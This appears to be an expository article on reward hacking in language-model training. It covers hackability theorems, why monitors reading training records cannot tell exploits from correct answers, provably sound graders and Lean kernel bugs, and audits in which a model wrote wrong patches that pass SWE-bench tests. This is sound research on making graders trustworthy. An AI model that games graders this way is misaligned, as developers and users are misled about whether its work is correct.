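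Theorem 1 of the paper covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means a set with room to adjust all the action probabilities a little in every direction. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set and neither is constant, they must rank all its policies in the same order. The theorem applies to the set of all policies and to the set of policies whose reward is within some margin of the best, so ignoring poor policies doesn't avoid the result.

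The proof is simplest when a policy can choose at random, at the start, which of two other policies to follow. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixing those two produces every value in between, depending on the percentage given to the best policy. If another policy were worth as much as the 30% mixture under one reward and the 50% mixture under the other, the 40% mixture would be better than it under the first reward and worse under the second, so the pair would be hackable. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, which means the ranking of policies is the same under both.

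For a single task with a yes-or-no grader, agreeing on the ranking means that the grader accepts exactly the correct answers. It must have no false positives and no false negatives. This makes "unhackable" stricter than "exploit-free" for any grader that accepts some answers and rejects others, on a task that has both right and wrong answers. (A grader that accepts everything counts as unhackable, because its reward never changes.)

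Suppose the correct answers to a question are "1/2" and "0.5", and the grader accepts only "1/2". The grader never accepts a wrong answer, so it has no exploits. One policy always writes "0.5". Another writes "1/2" a tenth of the time and "0.7" otherwise.

| Policy | Reward | True success |
|---|---|---|
| Always "0.5" | 0 | 1 |
| "1/2" 10% of the time, "0.7" 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Switching from the policy that always writes "0.5" to the mixed one raises reward from 0 to 0.1 but lowers true success from 1 to 0.1, so the grader is hackable even though it has no exploit.

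If a grader has no exploits, a policy's true success equals its reward plus the probability that it gives a correct answer the grader rejects, so true success is never lower than the reward. A policy that earns 0.99 is correct at least 99% of the time, even though Theorem 1 implies that hackable pairs still exist among policies that score that high. As training raises the reward, it raises this minimum too. If the grader accepts even one wrong answer, there is no such minimum, because a policy could submit that answer every time.

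The definition also ignores the path that training takes. In the example, a policy that always writes "0.5" gets no reward, so training has nothing to reinforce and does not push it towards the mixed policy. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path. They call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen. Moya and colleagues work out when hacking does happen under idealised training. Overall correctness falls if the policy loses correct answers that the grader rejects faster than it gains correct answers that the grader accepts.

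Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues is more encouraging. They originally stated that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the theory to agents that plan with a flawed model of their environment, corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. These counts record how often each policy takes each action in each state. For a question answered in one step, they are the probabilities of the answers.

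The case of exactly two policies shows why the condition is needed. Two points always lie on a line. Any reward ranks the two policies the same way as the true reward, ranks them the opposite way, or ties them, which makes it equivalent, hackable or constant, respectively. The correction is small, and according to the paper that makes it, the broader conclusions of Skalse and colleagues are unaffected. The paper also gives a new proof of Theorem 1. If some small change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other, a step in that direction produces a hackable pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rewards rank the policies alike.

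If three policies always write "1/2", "0.5" and "0.7" respectively, the grader that accepts only "1/2" is unhackable because it never reverses a ranking. It does tie the last two policies, which differ in true success. More generally, when each policy gives one fixed answer, a grader is hackable only if it accepts some wrong answer and rejects some correct one. The five-test grader for the digit task never rejects the correct table, so it counts as unhackable on such policies even though it accepts almost $10^{95}$ wrong ones. For these policies, "unhackable" therefore no longer implies "exploit-free".

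Theorem 2 covers finite sets of policies, and a language model stored on a computer can represent only finitely many. But the theorem shows only that some unhackable reward exists, which is no reason to think that a developer's grader is unhackable. The model's policies also mix many answers, as the pair in the table does, and that pair is enough to make the grader hackable.

### What a monitor can learn from verdicts

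If nobody can certify a grader in advance, a developer might hope to notice exploits during training. In a September 2026 paper, Moya and colleagues ask how much the training record alone can reveal. They assume a generous record, which holds every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. They also assume that the grader stays fixed, that it accepts every correct answer, and that the verdicts are the only indication of correctness in the record.

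They then compare two possible worlds, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training depends only on the grader's verdicts, which are the same in both worlds. With the same random draws, the policy writes the same answers, receives the same rewards and makes the same updates, so the two records are identical. A monitor that reads only the record therefore raises alarms at the same rate in both worlds. If it raises an alarm 80% of the time when there are exploits, it also raises a false alarm 80% of the time when there are none. A longer record doesn't help, because it would also be the same in both worlds.

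Knowing that exploits exist isn't enough to find them either. Moya and colleagues take a world with both correct answers and exploits, and swap the labels on every accepted answer. The record is again the same, so the monitor labels a given accepted answer the same way in both worlds, although the correct label differs. In at least one world, it therefore mislabels that answer at least half the time. The same swap defeats any rule for adjusting training that relies on the record alone, because an adjustment that makes exploits rarer in one world makes correct answers rarer in the other.

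One common precaution is to penalise the policy for drifting far from its starting point. This limits how much damage training can do, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A standard measure of the drift is KL divergence. If the KL divergence is at most 0.02, the probability of submitting an exploit can rise or fall by at most 0.1.

The paper tests this with a small language model that must replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checks only the last two digits, and each prompt contains a hint that gets those two right and earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers supplied true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers and used them to correct the training updates, 95.2% were correct.

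The theorems exclude a monitor that is guaranteed to work no matter which accepted answers are correct, but they don't show that every monitor fails. The record includes the text of the answers, and a reader who knows what "larger" means can see that "return the second digit" is wrong. That reader is using knowledge of the task, which Moya and colleagues say can rule out some of the possible worlds. Another language model can read the answers instead, but then its own mistakes matter, and the original grader's verdicts can't reveal them.

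### Arbitrary graders and chosen graders

One objection is that these results are about arbitrary graders, while designers choose theirs. In the zeros task, the grader is hard to certify because of an unnecessary rule. Without that rule, the proof that the grader has no exploits takes one line. The coNP result rules out a fast method that works for every grader, but a developer needs only one grader and one proof. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this either, since a grader can impose a time limit or reject any program it can't analyse. Even Theorem 1 allows a grader with no exploits when a task has a single correct answer in a fixed format, because the grader can accept only that exact string.

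This uses Wentworth's own point to support the opposite conclusion. The programmer in the commenter's example has an easier job than the reviewer because the programmer can stick to familiar kinds of code. Someone who designs a grader can likewise stick to graders that are simple enough to prove sound.

That freedom has limits. A developer who builds thousands of software tasks from existing projects usually reuses their test suites, which nobody wrote to make a proof possible. When a language model does the grading, its rules are spread over billions of parameters, so no one can find an unnecessary rule and delete it. Another commenter under Wentworth's 2024 post pointed out that "Which fridge is best for me?" isn't a computational problem at all, because nobody has written down what counts as a correct answer. Without that specification, a designer can't prove a grader sound.

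## The view that some graders can be proved sound in advance

When a task has a written specification, its designer can sometimes prove in a few lines that the grader rejects every wrong answer. The designer only has to do this once, before training, and each answer then takes the same small amount of work to grade. Many of the examples supporting this middle position are older than language models and come from work on getting trustworthy results from untrustworthy programs.

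### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Each entry of a matrix product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second, so the top-left entry below is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19.

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a model submits a matrix $C$ with 51 where the 50 should be. The grader could redo the multiplication and compare. A cheaper method goes back to a 1977 paper by Rusins Freivalds, which *Freivalds’ Algorithm* (2024) explains. The grader picks a random vector $r$, here with entries that are 0 or 1 with equal chance, and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. It computes $Br$ first, which is only a vector, so it never multiplies one matrix by another. A correct $C$ always passes. For the wrong one there are four cases:

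| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

The check catches this error half the time, and it catches any wrong matrix, of any size, at least that often. To see why, let $D = C - AB$ be the table of errors. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has some entry $d$ that isn't zero, say in column $j$. Suppose the grader has drawn every entry of $r$ except $r_j$. In the row that contains $d$, the other entries, each multiplied by its entry of $r$, add up to some number $s$, so the final total is $s$ if $r_j=0$ and $s+d$ if $r_j=1$. At most one of these totals is zero, and the grader accepts only if the total is zero, so it accepts with probability at most one half.

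With 20 independent vectors, the bound falls to $2^{-20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576:

$$\forall C \neq AB:\; \Pr_r[\text{the grader accepts } C] \le 2^{-20}.$$

This grader isn't strictly exploit-free, because any wrong matrix could pass by chance. But the bound holds whatever the policy submits. If a policy submits ten million wrong products during training, the grader should accept about ten of them at most. With 40 vectors, the chance that it accepts even one is below 1 in 100,000. The policy also can't rely on repeating a wrong answer that passed, because the same answer will almost certainly fail next time.

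In the digit task, five random tests missed a table with a single wrong cell 95% of the time. Five of Freivalds' random vectors miss a single wrong entry about 3% of the time, whatever the size of the matrix. Each entry of $Cr$ sums a random selection of entries from one row, so a single error in the row has a 50% chance of changing the sum.

The saving depends on the size of the matrices. The schoolbook method needs $n^3$ multiplications for two $n \times n$ matrices, and each vector needs about $3n^2$. In the 2×2 example, checking with one vector takes 12 multiplications, while redoing the product takes only 8. Checking with twenty vectors takes as many multiplications as redoing the product at $n=60$. At $n=1{,}000$ it takes 60 million against a billion, and at $n=10{,}000$ the grader does about 1/167 of the work. There are faster ways to multiply, but even the fastest known takes more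 than $n^2$ steps, and Raskhodnikova notes in *Randomness in Computing* (2022) that the fastest known check without randomness is to redo the multiplication.

Now suppose the grader always uses the vector (1, 0). The matrix with 51 in it passes every time, and so does any matrix with the right first column, such as one whose second column is all zeros. A larger fixed set has the same weakness. Programmers often fix the seed of a random-number generator so that their results repeat, and a grader that does this draws the same 20 vectors for every answer. For matrices with 1,000 columns, anyone who knows the vectors can find an error that all of them miss by solving 20 equations in 1,000 unknowns. Ruling out such errors would take 1,000 independent vectors, and checking with that many takes more computation than multiplying the matrices. So the guarantee holds only if the grader draws its random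 vectors after the model submits its answer, from a source the model can't read or predict.

The version in *Freivalds’ Algorithm* needs only one random number. It does all arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, keeping only remainders after division by $p$, and uses the vector $(1, r, r^2, \dots, r^{n-1})$ for a random $r$ below $p$. An error in a row then becomes a polynomial in $r$ of degree at most $n-1$, which has at most $n-1$ roots, so a wrong matrix passes with probability at most $(n-1)/p$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and a prime just above a billion, that is about one in a million with a single vector. However, using remainders creates an exploit, because an entry that is wrong by exactly $p$ has the right remainder and always passes. If the task is about non-negative whole numbers, the designer has to choose a prime larger than any entry of the true product and reject submitted entries of $p$ or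 more.

### Program checkers

Nothing in the argument for Freivalds' check depends on where the matrix came from. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, made this independence part of a definition. A program $P$ is supposed to compute some function and has returned an output for an input $x$. A *program checker* may toss coins and run $P$ on other inputs, and for any chosen $k$ it must meet two conditions:

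- If $P$ is right on every input, the checker accepts its output on $x$ with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$.
- If the output on $x$ is wrong, the checker accepts it with probability at most $2^{-k}$, whatever program $P$ is.

"Whatever program" includes one written to fool the checker. If $P$ is right on $x$ but wrong elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject, so it can reject a correct answer from a flawed program. An old grant abstract in the Grantome database describes the idea as a middle ground between proving a program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

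One of the best-known checkers tests a program $P$ that decides whether two networks have the same structure, meaning that renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. Suppose $P$ reports that networks $G$ and $H$ differ. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles the names of its nodes, and asks $P$ whether the result has the same structure as $G$. The expected reply is yes if the checker chose $G$ and no if it chose $H$. If the networks differ, a correct program always gives the expected reply. If they have the same structure, the shuffled copy looks the same whichever network was chosen, so $P$ gives the expected reply only half the time. After twenty rounds, the chance that a wrong report passes is again 1 in 1,048,576.

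If $P$ reports instead that the networks match, the checker can work out the renaming by marking nodes one at a time and using $P$ to test whether the marked networks still match. It then tests the renaming directly. The renaming is a witness to the match that anyone can check. Nobody knows a short witness for every pair that differs, so the checker uses coin tosses for those pairs.

A developer could use the same method in training, with the policy in place of $P$ and the grader sending it further questions. But the definition assumes that $P$ is a fixed function, which always gives the same reply to the same question, while an agent can remember earlier questions and change its replies. The proof for networks still holds for an agent with memory, because the shuffling hides the result of the coin flip from any program. For other checkers, a designer would have to prove separately that the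 guarantee holds when the agent has memory.

### Answers that carry a witness

*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (2011), by Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, explains that a *certifying algorithm* produces a witness along with each output, and a separate checker tests the two together. For example, the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6. A grader that only tests whether the submitted number divides both would also accept 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the model must also submit integers $s$ and $t$ with $30s + 42t$ equal to its answer. For 6, it can submit 3 and −2, since 90 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides 30 and 42 also divides 90 − 84, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The same argument works for every pair of numbers and every submission, so this grader has no exploits.

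In 2011 Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer published a long survey of such algorithms, and *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) dates the proposal to that survey. Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* traces the idea further back, to al-Khwarizmi's multiplication and to the extended Euclidean algorithm, which produces the $s$ and $t$ above. Mehlhorn claims only that he and Näher were the first to make it the design principle of a large software library, LEDA, in 1995.

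Mehlhorn's slides on matching show how little someone has to understand to trust a checker. Suppose Ana can paint or do plumbing, while Ben and Cy can only paint. Each person takes at most one job, and each job goes to at most one person. The model outputs two pairs, Ana with plumbing and Ben with painting, as the most possible. It also outputs a witness, which is a set of people and jobs that includes at least one member of every possible pair. Here the set is Ana and painting. Each of these can be in only one pair, so there can't be more than two pairs.

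It's much harder to prove that problems like this one, where pairs join two separate groups, always have a witness of the right size. But a user doesn't need that theorem, because if it were false, the grader would sometimes reject a correct answer but still never accept a wrong one. In these examples, soundness is easier to prove than completeness.

Because the checker is a short program, people can also prove that its code is right. Rizkallah reports in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* that she and her colleagues had done this for checkers from LEDA, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. Mehlhorn adds that a company can keep its program secret and publish only the checker. This suits language models, which are in effect secret because nobody can read their inner workings.

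According to Mehlhorn, every deterministic program has a certifying counterpart that gives a witness for every output, but programs that accept a small chance of error in exchange for speed, such as Freivalds' check, do not, because the witnesses would expose their occasional errors. For deterministic programs, the result only guarantees that a witness exists, and a designer still has to find one with a simple argument behind it.

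### Proofs that a formula has no solution

The grader for the string of zeros in the previous section had an unnecessary rule that accepted one wrong answer for each solution of a formula $F$. With all four parts, $F$ has no solution, and three steps prove it:

1. From "$a$ or $b$" and "not $a$ or $b$", conclude $b$. If $a$ is true, the second part forces $b$, and if $a$ is false, the first does.
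2. From "$a$ or not $b$" and "not $a$ or not $b$", conclude not $b$, by the same reasoning.
3. Steps 1 and 2 contradict each other, so no values satisfy $F$.

These three lines are also a certificate that the grader accepts only the correct string. Each step follows a fixed rule, called resolution, and a simple program can check it regardless of how anyone found the proof.

*SAT solvers*, programs that search for solutions to logical formulas, produce proofs like this at a much larger scale. If a solver finds a solution, it prints it, and checking it takes one pass through the formula. If it finds none, it writes out the steps that rule out every solution. Solvers are long, heavily optimised programs that often contain bugs, so users have good reason not to trust a "no solution" result without a proof. Common proof formats allow some steps stronger than resolution. In one of them, LRAT, each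 step lists the earlier lines that justify it, so the checker never has to search.

Several groups have proved the checkers themselves correct. For one of these, cake_lpr, the theorem covers the machine code that runs. For every formula and every proof file, if the program accepts the file, the formula has no solution. This has the form of a guarantee that a grader has no exploits, with the proof file as the answer, and it holds even for files that a faulty solver or a language model produces. One theorem covers every formula, so a developer with ten thousand such tasks doesn't need a separate certificate for each.

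Grading takes little computation relative to the length of the proof, but the proof can be enormous. In 2016 the computer scientist Marijn Heule and two colleagues showed that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of one colour satisfy $a^2+b^2=c^2$, but that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. A colouring that works for the numbers up to 7,824 fits in 978 bytes, at one bit per number. The proof that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825 took up 200 terabytes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Are computers ready to solve this notoriously unwieldy math problem?* (2021). Other researchers later confirmed the result with a checker that they had proved correct. For some families of formulas, every resolution proof is exponentially long, which fits the belief that no kind of short evidence works for all unsatisfiable formulas. The grader is still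 sound on such tasks, but no policy could write out a proof for it to accept.

### Lean and its kernel

A *proof assistant* checks proofs in mathematics generally, as these checkers do for formulas. Lean is probably the most widely used one in AI training. A user writes a theorem in Lean's formal language and then a proof, usually by calling *tactics*, which are programs that search for parts of the proof. The tactics produce a *proof term*, a complete record of the argument, and a small program called the *kernel* checks it.

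The proof term for the theorem "if $p$ and $q$, then $q$ and $p$" is a function that takes a pair, evidence for $p$ and evidence for $q$, and returns the pair in the opposite order. Lean's kernel works out what kind of thing the function returns and compares that with the theorem. If the function returned the pair in its original order, it would prove "$p$ and $q$", and the kernel would reject it. The kernel checks the function no matter who or what wrote it, so a bug in a tactic can't make the system unsound, as Lean's reference manual explains.

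A proof can cover the 64-bit version of the digit task, which has $2^{128}$ pairs of inputs, too many to test. The model can submit its function with a proof that, for all $a$ and $b$, the result is at least $a$, at least $b$, and equal to one of them. The proof has two cases, depending on which input is larger, and the kernel checks it almost instantly. A function that is wrong on even one of the $2^{128}$ pairs has no such proof. However, the grader also rejects a correct function if its author can't supply the proof.

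Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, apply the method to cryptographic code in use. They translate Rust programs into Lean, state what the code should do, and have AI systems write the proofs. They conclude that AI output "cannot compromise soundness", because the kernel checks every proof. The result still depends on their translation tools being correct, because the theorem is about the Lean version of the program.

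#### What a developer still has to trust

Lean's designers are more cautious when a proof might come from an adversary. Their manual's section on validating proofs, also from Lean, separates honest attempts from malicious ones and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. It recommends a series of checks, each of which closes a gap in the one before:

| Check | What it catches that the one before can miss |
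|---|---|
| Build the file without errors or warnings | Gaps in the theorem's own proof, honest mistakes in tactics |
| List the axioms that the proof uses | Gaps in earlier lemmas, extra assumptions |
| Replay the stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems that low-level code added without a check |
| Run *comparator* with a second kernel | Code that attacks the system, a changed theorem statement, a bug in one kernel |

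The first two rows matter even without an attacker. Lean has a keyword, *sorry*, that stands in for a missing proof so that people can work on a file in stages. If a lemma ends in *sorry*, a theorem that relies on it still gets the blue marks that normally mean "proved". The theorem's list of axioms shows the gap, because Lean treats the missing proof as an assumption. For a sound proof, that list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms.

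The last row covers answers that run code while being graded. Building a Lean file runs code that its author wrote, and that code can do anything the computer allows. Lean's *Comparator* therefore builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data. It then checks the data outside the sandbox and confirms that the theorem matches a statement the task's author wrote separately. According to the manual, users must still trust Lean's logic, the comparator program, the sandbox, and the theorem statement, and must assume that no bug affects every kernel in use at once.

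#### Kernel bugs in 2026

Most mistakes in a grader affect one task, but a soundness bug in a proof assistant's kernel affects every task. Such a bug usually lets someone prove False, Lean's name for a statement with no proof, and every other theorem follows from False in one step. Developers fixed two of these bugs in Lean within a week in July 2026. According to the notes Lean (2026) published on 22 July, Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting the bug required malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was safe.

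The second bug did get past comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. He made it with AI assistance, and it contained no *sorry*. As *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False three days later, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. The kernel had skipped part of the checking for one kind of data type.

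Comparator can also run nanoda, an independent kernel in a different programming language, which didn't have this bug but had another. Lean (2026) confirms that Kumar's demonstration used both bugs, so each kernel accepted the same false proof for a different reason. An attacker doesn't need a shared bug, so cross-checking can fail even though a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be in another, which is the usual argument for cross-checking, given in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the sets of false proofs that two kernels accept, running both is safe only if $E_1 \cap E_2$ is empty, and two unrelated bugs can still let through the same false proof. The manual's condition that no single bug affects every kernel is therefore too weak.

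The problem extends beyond the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that a later flaw in a function for cutting up strings let researchers display a nonsensical "proof" of the theorem with Lean's marks of approval. The researchers found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Other proof assistants have had similar problems, and the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many others.

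These bugs are rare, and the people who found them reported them. But AI systems helped find all three, which makes them exploits in the full sense. The claim by Klaus and colleagues therefore holds only if the kernel has no bugs, and in the summer of 2026 it had at least two.

#### A checker with its own proof

One remedy is to prove the kernel correct, as others did for SAT proof checkers. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a version of the kernel written in Lean itself, with proofs that parts of it are correct. The work had already exposed one soundness bug. Because this version is derived from the official kernel, it probably shares some of that kernel's faults, according to Lean's test site.

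Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. This proof assumes set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The checkers had a prominent trial in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the AI model Claude, and it is a Lean library of about 17 million lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof a day after its release.

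They had run Lean's official kernel, the two proved checkers and several others on an exported copy that contained no running code. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reports that they also compared the theorem with Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, using two independent tools. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche a little over three. Another checker at first gave false negatives on five of the 175,187 files because they exceeded its step limit, and it accepted them once the limit was higher.

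Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge himself as saying that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and no readable account of the argument existed at the time. Neither fact weakens the check, because a sound kernel can check a proof correctly even if nobody understands it.

Confidence in the Riemann proof concerns one answer, while the theorem about con-leche covers every answer. A reader still needs some reason to believe that theorem, but its proof is a single fixed object that no policy chooses, and many people can examine it with different tools before any training starts. A certificate therefore reduces the guarantee to a question about one answer, whether the theorem's proof is correct, and the argument from easy checking applies to that question.

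### The conditions these graders share

In all of these cases, somebody had written down exactly what counts as correct, such as "$C$ equals $AB$" or "this formula has no solution." A certificate can only show that the grader matches what is written, so even a perfect kernel will accept a proof of a theorem whose statement is wrong or weaker than its author intended.

A specification isn't enough, as the 64-bit function showed before it came with a proof. The grader also needs a way to check any possible answer reliably with little work. For the matrix product, algebra provides this, since one error affects half of all random sums. In the other cases, the model has to supply a proof or a pair of coefficients, which moves work from the grader to the model. A model that could compute a greatest common divisor but couldn't find $s$ and $t$ would get no reward, so training would have no success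 to reinforce. Finding $s$ and $t$ takes little extra work, because the standard algorithm produces both along the way. For a large program, writing the proof can take far more effort than writing the code.

Finally, the answer must not be able to change or predict what the grader does. A matrix of numbers satisfies this as long as the grader draws its vectors after the matrix is submitted and reads the numbers safely. A Lean submission satisfies it only after comparator has turned it into plain data. Builders of software tasks can do something similar by taking the agent's work as a text file of changes and applying it to a fresh copy of the project that the agent can't reach. This doesn't work when the task is to send payment requests or rearrange a live system, because the actions themselves are the answer, and a proof would have to cover every side effect.

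## How often graders in use accept wrong answers, by type of task

Most graders in use, unlike the best proof checkers, have no proof of soundness, so how often they accept wrong answers has to be measured. The same percentage can mean different things in different studies. Some report the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and others report the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Audits of software tasks tend to report the share of tasks for which somebody found at least one wrong answer that passes.

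### Answer matching in mathematics

Graders that match final answers in mathematics usually rely on hand-written rules for notation. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such graders that developers often use in training. They took 1,000 questions from each of four collections of problems, generated two responses to each question, and had the AI model GPT-4o label whether each response agreed with the stored answer. To check these labels, two people labelled 1,000 of the responses, and GPT-4o agreed closely with them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The table gives results on responses from one strong reasoning model. Its second column covers all four collections, and the other two cover an easier and a harder collection.

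| Grader | Accepted answers that are right | Correct answers accepted, MATH | Correct answers accepted, Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 100% | 92% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 100% | 95% | 86% |
| Hugging Face | 99–100% | 95% | 88% |

The highest share of wrong answers among those accepted was 1.2%, for the Hugging Face grader on Skywork-OR1. Graders reject right answers far more often than they accept wrong ones. For example, one question has a stored answer of π/4, and a response of 45° fails. On a set of general science questions, the Hugging Face grader accepted only 47% of the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. These graders reject anything their rules don't recognise, which is what the defender of the asymmetry recommended under Wentworth's post.

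The figure of 99% or more covers only the comparison step. GPT-4o judged whether a response agreed with the stored answer, so if the stored answer is wrong, a response that repeats the mistake counts as right. Stored answers can be unreliable. In one sample of database-query tasks, which Gupta and Joshi also cite, 62% had annotation errors. Comparing answers also doesn't check the reasoning, so none of these numbers count lucky guesses, which are false positives if the task's author wanted a valid derivation.

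The test also used ordinary attempts at the problems, which may never trigger a grader's flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that accepts answers that are off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000, whenever the stored answer is 10,000 or larger. A rule that tolerated a relative error of one part in 10,000 would behave this way. That tolerance is sensible for a measured length but wrong for a counting problem. If no response in a test set misses a large number by exactly one, the grader will get a perfect score.

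### Tests for short programs

Test suites tend to err in the other direction and accept wrong programs. Zhang (2026) measured this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A separate project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang drew 16 programs for each of 378 exercises from a small language model and ran both sets of tests on them. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. These failures were concentrated in a minority of exercises, and 143 of the 216 with enough data to compare had none.

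A program that fails an extra test isn't necessarily wrong, since the test may be faulty. Zhang checked this on a different set of programs. In training runs that used the original tests as the grader, 2,821 programs earned the reward but failed the extra tests. Zhang classified each one under written rules that a human adjudicator had signed. Some were correct programs that a faulty test rejected. Others failed on inputs that the exercise doesn't allow, followed a different output convention, or ran out of time. The remaining 1,342 (47.6%) were wrong.

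This percentage has a wide margin, from about 36% to 61%, because many of the programs come from the same few exercises. It also fell from 68.8% under the first set of rules to 59.9% under the next and 47.6% under the last, as the review turned up more harmless causes. Zhang argues that the final number deserves more trust because every revision could only lower it. That is fair, but it also means that more review might lower it again. The same procedure with two other small models gave 45.4% and 62.8%.

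If about half of the failures in the first measurement were also really wrong, around 7% of the programs that passed the original tests were false positives. This estimate is rough because the two sets of programs differ, and it leaves out wrong programs that pass both sets of tests. HumanEval, a collection similar to MBPP, shows the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that when another group expanded its tests by a factor of 80, the measured success rates of models fell by up to 28.9%.

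### Tests borrowed from software projects

Larger coding tasks are often graded with the project's own test suite. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the model receives a Python project with a reported bug and submits a patch. 93 Python developers reviewed the tasks before the benchmark's release, so its tests may be better than most.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for exploits in 50 of these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to change what the program does, and so be wrong, while still passing the tests. It had three rounds per task and could use the logs of earlier failures in the second and third. Rajan ran the benchmark's own grading program on each patch in an isolated copy of the project's software. One task was excluded because its official solution didn't pass. In 14 of the other 49 tasks, about 29%, at least one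 wrong patch passed. Nine of those tasks had a passing patch in the first round, and the other five had one only in later rounds. The model usage cost about six dollars.

Rajan repeated the audit on R2E-Gym, a collection of thousands of tasks built for training. This sample had 20 tasks from six projects, and the model got only one attempt at each. One task failed during setup and three patches could not be applied, which left 16 usable tasks. Wrong patches passed on four of them, or 25%.

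These are small samples, and the work has a single author. If the tasks were a random draw, 14 of 49 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 42%, and 4 of 16 with anything from 10% to 50%. The SWE-bench sample isn't a random draw, since all 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, the astronomy library astropy and the web framework Django. Rajan also counts an attempt as successful if the tests pass, and relies on the instructions given to the model that wrote the patch to establish that it is wrong. The paper reports no human review of the 14 patches. In Zhang's study, careful review cut the count of apparent errors by half, so a similar review might lower Rajan's figure too.

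#### Do real submissions benefit?

Ordinary models may never submit the exploits that people write on purpose. To test this, Rajan compared the pass rates of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified on the 14 flagged tasks and on the other 35. Pass rates were 25.6 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks. When Rajan compared only tasks that human reviewers had rated as equally difficult, the gap shrank to 14.1 points (95% confidence interval 11.8 to 16.5). It was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions. Rajan concludes that models do produce wrong patches that pass, and do so more often on the flagged tasks.

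The interval is narrower than the evidence justifies because the many submissions all faced the same 49 tasks. If the 14 flagged tasks are easier in some way that the ratings miss, nearly every submission will show a gap. Controlling for the ratings already removed 45% of the gap, and finer ratings might remove more. Nobody examined the submitted patches on these tasks to see which were wrong. SWE-ABS, which Rajan cites, gives more direct evidence because it tested patches themselves. Its strengthened version of the benchmark's tests rejected 19.7% of the agents' patches that had passed the original tests. As with MBPP, some of those rejections may be due to mistakes in the new tests.

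#### Writing more tests

The natural repair for a grader that accepts a wrong patch is a new test that the patch fails. Rajan tried this on 11 tasks, chosen with a quality score that combines how well the tests separate good patches from bad, how many exploits got through, and two weaker signals. (The score rated only 12 of the 50 tasks as needing repair or removal, so at least two of the 14 flagged tasks scored well enough to be left alone.)

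In the first version, a language model wrote the new tests, and a language model acting as judge read each one and decided whether it would catch the wrong patch. The judge approved repairs for ten of the 11 tasks. Rajan then ran eight of the approved tests. Only one worked as intended, passing the correct solution and failing the wrong patch. Six failed the correct solution, and the last could not run because of the test file's structure. One of the six asserted that a Django function decodes special characters in web pages, when it encodes them. Another checked for the wrong default value of a parameter. The judge reasoned sensibly about what each test would check if it worked, but missed that most of the tests were broken.

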